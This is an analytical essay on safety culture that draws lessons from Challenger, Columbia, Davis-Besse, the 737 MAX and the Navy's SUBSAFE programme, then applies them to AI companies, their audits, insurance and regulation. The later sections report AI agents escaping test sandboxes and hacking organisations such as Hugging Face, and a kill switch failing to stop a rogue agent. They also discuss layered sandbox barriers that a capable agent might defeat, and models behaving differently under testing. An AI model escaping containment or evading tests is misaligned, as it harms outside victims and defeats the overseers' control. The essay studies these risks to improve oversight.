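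The industry has since started to measure process safety more directly. In its 2025 review of the disaster, quoted in Safety+Health, the CSB credits companies with developing and tracking safety indicators. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

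The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints of its booster rockets, but the cold made them too stiff to do so. Hot gas escaped and ruptured the fuel tank.

Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who compared NASA with air traffic control, called this process the "normalisation of deviance". The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When it did on an early flight, engineers studied the damage, decided that the seal would still hold, and let the shuttle fly again. After that, they compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each decision seemed reasonable, but together they led engineers to treat a fault as normal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises her explanation as a mixture of social,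 cultural, organisational, political and economic conditions that obscured safety concerns.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, attacked the reasoning. On one flight, gas had eaten into a ring to a third of the depth that would make it fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through when it shouldn't crack at all, the bridge has no safety factor. *Reflections on safety*, a post by a former spacecraft engineer on the OECD's AI policy website, quotes his view that the damage was a warning and that earlier successes did not make the next flight safe.

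The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger were very weak evidence that it was safe. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and its engineers put it at 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record hardly favoured the managers' figure. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

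The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers pushed back, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Feynman thought pressure to keep to the schedule had gradually loosened the safety criteria. Vaughan agreed that there was pressure, but in her account the managers followed their usual procedures and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. If she is right, threatening such managers with punishment would do little good, because they don't think they are doing anything wrong. They need somebody who still compares the damage with the original design.

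NASA redesigned the boosters, but the same thing happened again with a different part. In January 2003, about a minute after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Foam wasn't supposed to hit the shuttle, but it had done so on many flights, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. Managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

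The board that investigated Columbia concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The CSB, which modelled its BP inquiry on the Columbia investigation, quotes the board's warning against finding the broken part, blaming the nearest person and then assuming the problem is solved.

### Six more weeks at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was under pressure to keep producing electricity. The plant was well regarded, but in March 2002 workers found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of its reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding back the water.

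Staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns and had not cleaned them all off. Rust had also been clogging air filters inside the reactor building, so workers had to change them far more often than usual. The owner, FirstEnergy, had repeatedly postponed cutting openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

In 2001, after dangerous cracks were found at another plant, the NRC asked operators to inspect the nozzles of high-risk reactors by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. The NRC drafted an order to close the company's plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare the company money.

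FirstEnergy gained about six weeks of production by delaying the shutdown, and then the plant stayed shut for two years. An early shutdown would certainly have cost money, and nobody knew at the time that there was a hole, though the delay looks foolish in hindsight. The pressure to keep the plant running also affected the regulator. Even a strong regulator is not much of a safeguard if it starts worrying about the same costs as the company.

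### The 737 MAX

Boeing's trouble began with competition from Airbus, which announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010. The next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing responded by putting new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically.

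Airlines didn't want to send pilots who already flew the 737 back to a simulator. Boeing promised that they wouldn't have to, which gave it a strong commercial reason to treat the software as a minor change. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new system. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had already worked on a military tanker. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, while the MAX's relied on one at a time, and Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences.

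False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, and regulators grounded the MAX for well over a year.

Rivalry is hard to separate from ordinary cost-cutting, since Boeing would have wanted a cheaper aircraft anyway, but the promise about training makes sense mainly as a way to compete with Airbus. The case differs from nuclear power after Three Mile Island, where an accident at one utility threatened all the others. Boeing's crashes did not ground Airbus planes, so Airbus had much less reason to police Boeing.

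### How the US Navy certifies a submarine

The American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave the Navy's view of the cause to a congressional committee in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The boat had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. A shipyard had tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that this didn't delay the boat, and 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the boat's joints were probably bad. The Navy thinks that at least one gave way, that salt water then shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice blocked the air pipes needed to empty the ballast tanks and bring the boat up.

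Within two months the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what gets the boat back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy has to certify the boat's design, materials, construction and testing before sea trials, and reviews the boat again before allowing unrestricted operation.

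Certification depends on written evidence. When a shipyard replaces a valve that holds back sea water, someone must record what metal the valve is made of, the welder must sign for the weld, an inspector must record the pressure test, and an independent reviewer must check all of it. If a record is missing, the valve does not pass, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine, and the same rules apply to any later work on the valve.

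This could easily turn into box-ticking. At Texas City, too, staff signed off safety requirements, including some that nobody had met. To guard against this, the Navy's auditors also inspect a sample of the installed equipment and watch people work. They audit headquarters as well as the shipyards.

The programme also separates technical decisions from the schedule. Programme managers are responsible for cost and delivery dates. Technical authorities, who are named experts in particular fields, set the standards and decide whether to allow exceptions. A third office audits everyone. If a boat is running late, its programme manager can't waive a test without asking a technical authority, who isn't responsible for delivering the boat on time. At Thiokol, by contrast, managers with a customer waiting overruled the engineers.

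The separation isn't complete, because all three groups belong to the same Navy command and the official who gives a new submarine its final certification also runs the submarine building programme. But he has to verify that the others agree and resolve any dissent before he signs.

Many of the designers and senior managers also go to sea on the first trials, which gives them a personal reason to care about safety, as living beside the gunpowder mills did for E. I. du Pont. Every year staff watch a video about the *Thresher* and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

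### SUBSAFE's record and its own decay

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. It lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because the earlier period included two world wars and many primitive boats. Losses would probably have fallen without the programme, though perhaps not by as much.

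Accounts differ on why the *Scorpion* was lost. *Reflections on safety* blames the lack of certification, which it attributes to schedule pressure. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have prevented, and NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, now says the cause is unknown. The loss is therefore poor evidence for or against SUBSAFE.

The best evidence comes from the 1980s, when the programme began to decay. In 1984 the command ordered a full review, and the next year it made the safety office independent. Audits found discrepancies, and several components failed. A group of senior experts then examined the submarine facilities, with more urgency after Challenger. They found that past success had made people complacent and that people had started to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements. Hudson describes almost exactly this decline,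 but the Navy caught it before losing a certified submarine.

### Confessing to somebody else

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and flew into a mountain ridge near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report mistakes confidentially. But the FAA could also suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports as a neutral party. NASA's staff remove the names and send out warnings about urgent hazards. If a pilot unintentionally strays from his assigned altitude and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

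The main weakness of Reason's just culture is that workers have to trust their own boss. NASA's reporting scheme deals with this because pilots only have to trust NASA, which has no power over them. Airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but engines, training and collision warnings, among other things, have also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

Collecting reports is also easier than learning from them. In a 2024 report on aviation, the National Academies describe a survey of the FAA office that certifies aircraft. Staff said they felt free to raise concerns, but officials thought the office needed to share and use lessons better. Only 37% of employees replied, and those who feared retaliation may not have. NASA was running the airline reporting scheme before both shuttle disasters, yet it ignored similar warnings about the shuttles' O-rings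 and foam.

### What the lasting programmes share

Submarine certification and airline reporting both keep revealing problems after accidents have stopped. Weld records are required even when no submarine has sunk recently, and pilots report mistakes from flights that landed safely. This helps counter the complacency that Hudson attributes to success. Both systems also rely on people outside the chain of command responsible for meeting deadlines, and both have outlasted the people who set them up.

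Identifying problems isn't enough to sustain a safety culture. Several studies described many problems at BP, but the Baker panel found that the company's process safety staff were too weak to influence strategic decisions. The Navy, by contrast, can refuse to certify a submarine. The airline scheme has no such power, so it depends on the FAA and the airlines to act on what it finds.

A company may find SUBSAFE hard to copy. The Navy has deadlines and budgets, but no shareholders or commercial competitors. It can also spend heavily on a narrow aim, while a refinery has to manage hundreds of hazards.

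Studying only cases that ended in disaster can also make a common weakness, such as fatigue at BP, look like the deciding cause. The Baker panel found that all five of BP's American refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice, but only Texas City had the explosion. The five included Cherry Point, where relations between managers and workers were very good.

Selecting cases because they succeeded has the same drawback. The Columbia investigators held up three safety programmes as models, but two of them, SUBSAFE and the naval reactors programme, came from the nuclear navy. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* credits a culture of safety with the reactor programme's 55 years of success. The two navy programmes share sailors, discipline and a parent organisation, so they support a general rule less strongly than two unrelated successes would. Other organisations may have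 kept engineers just as independent of the schedule and still had accidents, and nobody would present them as models.

A single case can disprove a general claim. Texas City shows that a low injury rate does not guarantee a safe plant, and Columbia shows that an organisation can fix the part that failed without changing the habit that caused the failure. Showing that a remedy works takes much more evidence. The Navy's review in the 1980s comes closest, because the same organisation let its standards slip and then tightened them, but nobody knows whether a submarine would have sunk without the review.

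## Whether AI companies meet the conditions for a safety culture

The Navy created SUBSAFE after losing a submarine, and the airline reporting scheme followed a crash that killed 92 people. In 2023, when AI companies had had no such disaster, the risk researcher David Manheim wrote a preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, on what it would take for them to build a safety culture. He thought they needed one because most safety measures turn into box-ticking when people don't care about safety, as when carmakers cheated on emissions tests.

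But Manheim thought AI companies fell short on each of the usual conditions for a safety culture. Safety cultures normally rest on agreement about what the dangers are. People pay more attention when they regularly encounter the danger or could be hurt by it themselves. Routines such as checklists and drills maintain safe habits, and companies have to hire people who care about safety. AI companies had also inherited habits from academia, where few researchers think about the risks of their work, and from start-ups, which like to move fast and break things. Such habits are hard to change once they form.

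*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) made a similar case and warned that frequent failures can leave people numb to safety concerns.

Manheim was too generous to the older industries when he wrote that at airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals everything stops if there is a safety problem. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant kept running for weeks after the NRC wanted its reactor inspected. His conditions for a safety culture are still a useful checklist, and much had changed by October 2026.

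### Agreement about the danger

Everyone at a refinery agrees that petrol burns, but Manheim saw no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI. There is more agreement now, at least among executives. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most capable models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk agreed with him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", though he also said that labs whose experiments had become unsafe would have to shut down.

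Researchers disagree more about which dangers to focus on. Kroll and colleagues, who compare AI with Challenger and other disasters, refuse to treat AI as a disaster in itself and think speculation about future systems draws attention away from present harms. One of their examples is a model that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less had been spent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, worries mainly about systems far more capable than people, which might escape control altogether.

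Manheim may have asked for more agreement than a company needs. An engineer who fears hackers and one who fears a runaway model both have reason to limit a model's internet access during a test. They will disagree later, for instance over a model that passes every misuse test although nobody understands why it behaves as it does.

### Living with the consequences

E. I. du Pont slept beside his gunpowder mills. An AI engineer whose model harms somebody will probably read about it at a desk.

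When Manheim wrote, most of the harm he had in mind was also still to come, but that has changed. The introduction to WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) describes models that escaped from their test environments over the summer and hacked businesses and governments. The victims, such as the AI company Hugging Face, were outsiders, but AI staff now have real accidents to study, and some resigned over them.

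Lawsuits also make AI companies aware of some of the harm their products cause. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) mentions seven families who sued AI developers in November 2025, accusing chatbots of inducing psychosis and encouraging suicide. But a lawsuit goes to the legal department first, and the engineers who trained the model may hear little about it.

If a model escaped human control, its makers would be in as much danger as anyone else. This gives them a strong reason to care if they believe it could happen. But that possibility doesn't remind them of the danger on an ordinary working day, as a damaged mill wall would have reminded du Pont.

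### Rules people learn to ignore

Manheim argued that routines such as checklists deal with present risks, whereas most AI risks were in the future. Some have since arrived. Tom's Hardware mentions an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, an AI system that acts on its own. A company can test such a switch every week, as a refinery should test its relief valves, and can check before each experiment that the model has no route to the internet.

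The other half of the problem is whether a model would behave well if nobody were watching. No checklist covers this, and inspectors can't assess it until researchers know what to measure.

Rules may do harm if nobody can see their purpose. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that staff find such rules annoying and learn to ignore them. It suggests separating the rules that matter from those that only protect the company from blame. It also argues that restrictions meant only to slow AI down can work only if a regulator imposes them, because a company can't build a culture around rules its staff consider arbitrary.

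### Hiring people who care, and keeping them

Openness, one of the academic habits that worried Manheim, has largely gone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that outsiders can see little of how companies build, test and safeguard their systems. Start-up habits have lasted better. Kroll and colleagues describe companies that are always in a rush, talk of an "AI race" and release unfinished products that other people come to depend on. They also recall that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", which suggests the opposite of what Reason calls a reporting culture.

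Manheim's complaint about hiring looks weaker now, because AI companies did hire people who cared about safety. But OpenAI in particular has had trouble keeping them. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future systems, left in 2024. Fortune (2025) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman later explained such departures by saying that his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to a New Yorker profile cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

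Zvi thinks Anthropic works hard at its safety culture and that this shows in conversations with its technical staff. He has also met people there who assume they will muddle through because they are better at running things than their rivals. His evidence comes only from conversations, but similar confidence preceded several of the accidents in other industries.

A company can also care about safety without knowing how to run something dangerous, and the case that AI companies lack this knowledge became much stronger in October 2026.

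### Robinson's case for borrowing from airports

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI that month after three and a half years and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety.

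He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing systems, watching for problems and then strengthening safeguards. He told WBOI that this had worked well for chatbots. It is much more dangerous with agents, because they act in the world before anyone has found the problem. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports his view that the method inherently allows failures, whose consequences could grow as the systems become more capable. On Hudson's ladder, a company that improves safety mainly after things go wrong is at the reactive stage, although OpenAI's frameworks and reports look more like the calculative stage.

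Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields and to run their labs like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection. Robinson also wanted them to wait to build much more capable systems until new science made it possible to know that those systems would make safe choices when no one is watching.

He illustrates layers of protection with an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Other checks catch the mistake, so the plane doesn't crash. An AI lab could try something similar when it tests an agent in a sandbox, a closed computer environment. One engineer would set the network rules, a second would try to get past them, and a separate monitor would cut the connection if anything got out. If each barrier failed once in 100 tests, independently of the others, all three would fail together once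 in a million tests.

The barriers' failures probably would not be independent. If a single wrong assumption, such as a forgotten connection to a software library, defeats all three barriers once in 1,000 tests, the agent gets out about that often, and the extra layers achieve far less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Kroll and colleagues warn that redundancy can itself create new problems of coordination. AI adds a difficulty that airports don't have, because a capable agent might search for a way past each barrier in turn. Robinson also raises this problem, asking what happens if models become better at escaping from sandboxes than people are at building them.

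Older industries also learned their methods from disasters, often with designs that changed little for decades. A reactor engineer who joined an AI company would know how to run a shift handover or investigate a near miss, but not which near misses matter in a model released last month. That gap is a poor reason not to hire her, since the company can pair her with people who know the models.

### What his critics and colleagues said

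OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* quotes the company as saying, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* adds that the company was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Earlier detection would be a real improvement. But the reply mostly doesn't answer Robinson's criticism, because he was asking how much a company has to prove before it starts, and even a reactive company stops after an accident.

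Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI with Robinson, was more forthcoming. In comments that Zvi reproduces, he called the core of the critique correct and agreed that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. He attributed the problem to a change in the technology, saying that practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. He did not go as far as calling the culture broken, but Robinson also describes the need as new, so they are close on the practical question.

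An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended iterative deployment as a massive success. He argued that if it has now become too dangerous to continue, people will have learned that from iterative deployment. He was answering Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, who regretted having helped to spread the idea. Brundage objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knew about, because this speeds up releases without helping the company learn faster. He had no objection to learning what can only be learned from experience.

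Roon has a point about the past, since a company that had never released anything would know less about how its systems fail. But his argument holds only if every failure is small enough to recover from. Brundage's distinction also fits the history better, since NASA learned from the first damaged O-ring but very little from continuing to fly with damage it had come to expect.

Zvi accepted everything Robinson asked for but said it would not be enough for superintelligent systems that nobody knows how to align (make them reliably pursue what people want). In his view, AI companies needed nuclear-style precautions six months earlier. This is a strong objection to relying on borrowed practices alone. A nuclear safety case works because engineers know roughly how hot the fuel can get before it melts, and nobody has an equivalent number for a model's goals.

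It is less fair to Robinson, who calls alignment a science problem and says "we don't know how" to solve it. His second demand was that companies learn how before going much further. He and Zvi disagree about how bad things could get, but both think redundancy should come with a limit on how far companies go in the meantime.

### Permission to object

If OpenAI or a competitor took Robinson's advice, hired fifty people from airlines and power plants, and announced a new safety culture, Kroll and colleagues would expect little from the announcement. They borrow a comparison from Silbey to warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. They argue that culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate but doesn't carry out those actions.

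Their example is a junior pilot who overrides a senior one. A good culture makes it acceptable for her to speak up, but whether the override holds depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept the resulting delay or loss. If managers reopen the argument each time, the objector has to persuade them under deadline pressure, as Thiokol's engineers failed to do.

At an AI company, the equivalent would be a rule written before training starts. For example, if a model reached an outside network during a test, its release would stop until somebody outside the product team agreed to resume it. An engineer who noticed the breach would then only have to report it, whereas under a vaguer promise to take safety seriously, she would have to persuade her managers that the breach justified missing a launch.

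Appointing an official critic isn't much of a substitute. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or the group saw it as a formality. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviewers who can't veto a release among the typical failings of AI companies, but they offer more detailed evidence for the old disasters than for this claim.

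Kroll and colleagues also criticise companies for treating a model's test scores as proof of safety. At Chernobyl, parts that worked as designed combined to cause a disaster, and a model with excellent scores can still do harm if a company gives it the wrong job or too much access. This criticism is right, but they also count alignment research among the efforts to perfect a component, which seems too dismissive. Unlike a pump, a model might behave differently because it is being tested, so people need to understand the model as well as the organisation around it.

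### An auditor for the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information check AI companies' safety claims. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, because a company could pass a test of its public model while running a more powerful one internally with weaker safeguards. They would assess the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction.

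In the proposal, Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much they rely on the company's word. The first level matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more internal information and take less on trust. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

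By those standards, INPO's visits to nuclear plants probably resemble the second level, since a determined plant could presumably still hide something.

AI systems change so often that an audit can go out of date within days. The proposal therefore combines periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggested going further and requiring a company to prove its safety culture, perhaps by scoring well enough on an independent assessment. An assessor who checked what happened to reported problems would be harder to fool than one who relied on a survey.

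Manheim thought audits were most useful at companies that already took safety seriously, though other companies need them more. He also thought an audit could make a lack of safety common knowledge, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may avoid even that exposure. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" like the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Some of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and might gain from the plan, but the conflict of interest they identify is still real.

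### Whether AI companies share one fate

Companies could also inspect one another. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. They think such bodies can play an important part because the companies have the expertise. INPO's members had expertise too, but they also believed that an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

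Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, but he also describes an existential race for market share. A competitor's disaster may therefore hurt a company through the reaction that follows, or help it by letting it pick up the competitor's customers.

Let *p* be the chance that the government responds by restricting every company, *L* what a rival would lose if it did, and *G* what the rival would gain if only the guilty company suffered. The rival has a financial reason to prevent the disaster if

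*p × L > (1 − p) × G*

If a general shutdown would cost the rival $100 billion and winning the guilty company's customers would be worth $25 billion to the rival, its expected loss and gain are equal when *p*, the probability of a general shutdown, is 20%. If *p* is lower, the rival would profit on average from the disaster. It would be more like Airbus during the grounding of the 737 MAX than like a nuclear utility after Three Mile Island.

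Nobody knows *p*, but the response to the incidents of summer 2026 suggests that it was low for accidents of that size. Tom's Hardware reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document from President Trump in which they promised to police themselves. A disaster that killed many people might well provoke something harsher. A true loss of control would hurt the rival directly, whatever the government did, so executives who take that possibility seriously share a fate. This may be why some of them agreed with Amodei about slowing down. It also makes Manheim's first condition, agreement about the danger, even more important.

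The small number of frontier companies should help, since Olson expected small groups to find it easier to make everyone contribute. But new companies keep arriving. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining INPO. AI has no such body yet, and AI start-ups will probably be at least as reluctant to join one, since it would lack INPO's long record.

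### Letting a rival look inside

Nuclear utilities hardly competed when they founded INPO, so they lost little by letting one another's engineers in. An AI engineer who spent five weeks inside a competitor might take home the training method behind its next model. AI companies would have good reason to refuse such visits or show visitors very little.

Professional auditors would partly solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to test their security. An AI company could let a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors could then circulate lessons without naming the company, as INPO does.

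With hired auditors, though, the companies would lose some of what made INPO work. Many of the people who best understand how a frontier lab can go wrong work for its competitors. Chief executives may also find it easier to ignore an auditor than a room full of their peers. An AI body could keep the meeting of chief executives and have auditors supply the ratings, if antitrust law allowed it.

Trout notes that companies spend too little on safety research, partly because their rivals can use the results. A joint fund for this research might therefore be an easier place to start than joint inspections.

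### Making companies insure one another

The law gives nuclear utilities another reason to watch one another. Reddy says the Price-Anderson Act requires each operator to buy as much private insurance as it can, and makes all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Devanney says this made the plants one another's insurers, but that the utilities realised it only after Three Mile Island. This shared liability may have helped to sustain INPO.

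If six AI companies each had to pay up to $5 billion towards a disaster at any one of them, a measure that cut one company's yearly chance of disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 would be worth up to $5 million a year to each of the other five. This would pay for some inspectors, but it probably wouldn't persuade any company to give up a lead in the race for customers.

The insurance available in 2026 was much smaller than that. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that OpenAI could get only about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic was paying a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. Specialist policies covered at most $25 million to $50 million. More than 60 insurers had asked to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and state officials had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers can't see which models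 a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist, so they can't tell careful companies from careless ones, and an insurer that leaves the market gives neither kind a reason to improve.

CSIS suggests a database of AI incidents modelled on the airline reporting scheme, licensed organisations to verify companies' safeguards, and eventually a federal fund for losses too big for private insurers. It mainly wants more businesses to adopt AI, so its plan is only partly about disasters. The fund could make disasters more likely if companies came to expect the government to pay.

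Trout takes that problem more seriously. Insurance always tempts customers to be less careful, because somebody else will pay, so it improves safety only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh that temptation. He would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each company would then lose money if another was careless, and no competing insurer could win customers from the mutual by asking fewer questions. Trout would also forbid a company from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, because nobody outside the company would then check on it. He admits that such a mutual is unlikely to form unless the law requires it. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund the research.

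AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A company that investors considered dangerous would pay more interest. The bonds could raise more money than insurers are willing to risk, but investors would still have to judge the chance of something that has never happened. To do that, they would need audits like those Brundage and colleagues describe, just as the nuclear insurers rely on INPO's engineers.

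### Which regulator would stand behind them

An AI version of INPO would need a regulator behind it as its own "gorilla in the closet", and researchers have looked to the NRC and the FAA as models for one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds this work fairly optimistic but lists several obstacles. Regulators can't easily see why a model does what it does, technology companies control the systems and much of the information, and people may not agree on what counts as safe.

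Robinson also wants government involved. His essay was mainly about culture, but he told WBOI that government could make layers of protection an expectation. In another interview, summarised in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, he argued that advanced models need to be regulated like nuclear power or aviation.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) describes a week in June 2026 when the White House issued an order on AI innovation and security, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft bill. OpenAI may be sincerely willing to be regulated, but a company that expects a law also has a reason to help write it, as the US Chamber of Commerce had when it backed Nixon's job safety bill.

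In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) called for outside checks on developers' safety and confidential quarterly reports to the federal government. Companies would report how far AI systems had taken over AI research and how much people still supervised them, and would have to report major changes within four business days. The group chose this subject because automated research could make models improve too fast for any fixed schedule of safety standard reviews to keep up. Officials would learn of a problem sooner than they do now if they had enough expert staff to understand the reports.

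They would also need the power to act on what they read. CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, so the government can already intervene. But export controls are meant to limit who gets a technology, whereas the NRC can keep a reactor shut until its owner fixes the problem.

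## What AI companies have done when safety was costly

No American regulator had the NRC's power over AI companies in 2026, so the companies mostly decided for themselves when to stop. Their safety policies are weak evidence of how they decide, because policies are easy to write. Their actions when safety meant losing money or time are better evidence. Timing also matters, because a company that holds back a model before it has hurt anyone has probably looked for the danger, while one that stops after a break-in or a reporter's phone call may only be limiting the damage to itself.

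### A pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

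The argument for the change is reasonable. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the careless ones gain ground and the world may be no safer. But the new policy commits a company to pause only when it is comfortably ahead, when pausing would sacrifice little. It lets the company keep going when its rivals are close, which is when it is most tempted to cut corners.

### Four companies whose models hacked someone

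In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Similar incidents at three other companies soon became public, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them:

| Company | What its models did | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI said about a week later that its models were responsible |
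| Anthropic | Hacked three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
| Meta | Hacked another company | Meta blamed a misconfiguration during a test by the security firm Irregular |
| Google | Hacked three companies in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked |

Anthropic handled this best, because it searched its own records and published what it found. But it did so nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and it had evidently missed the break-ins when they happened. Google disclosed the event four months after it happened. It may not have known for all of that time, but it told the public only once a newspaper was asking.

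xAI, Elon Musk's company, which some reports call SpaceXAI, isn't on the list. It may have had no such incident, or it may not have looked. The large American factories that left injuries out of their records in the 1980s also seemed safer than they were, so a clean record says little until someone has checked it.

OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, describes what was probably a separate group of OpenAI agents, which began escaping onto the internet in May and turned a German website into a message board. The researchers who found the agents wrote that OpenAI seemed to know about the escape and never disclosed it. OpenAI didn't respond to NPR's questions about this. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models, said the public was relying on developers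 to investigate such incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that developers were doing neither.

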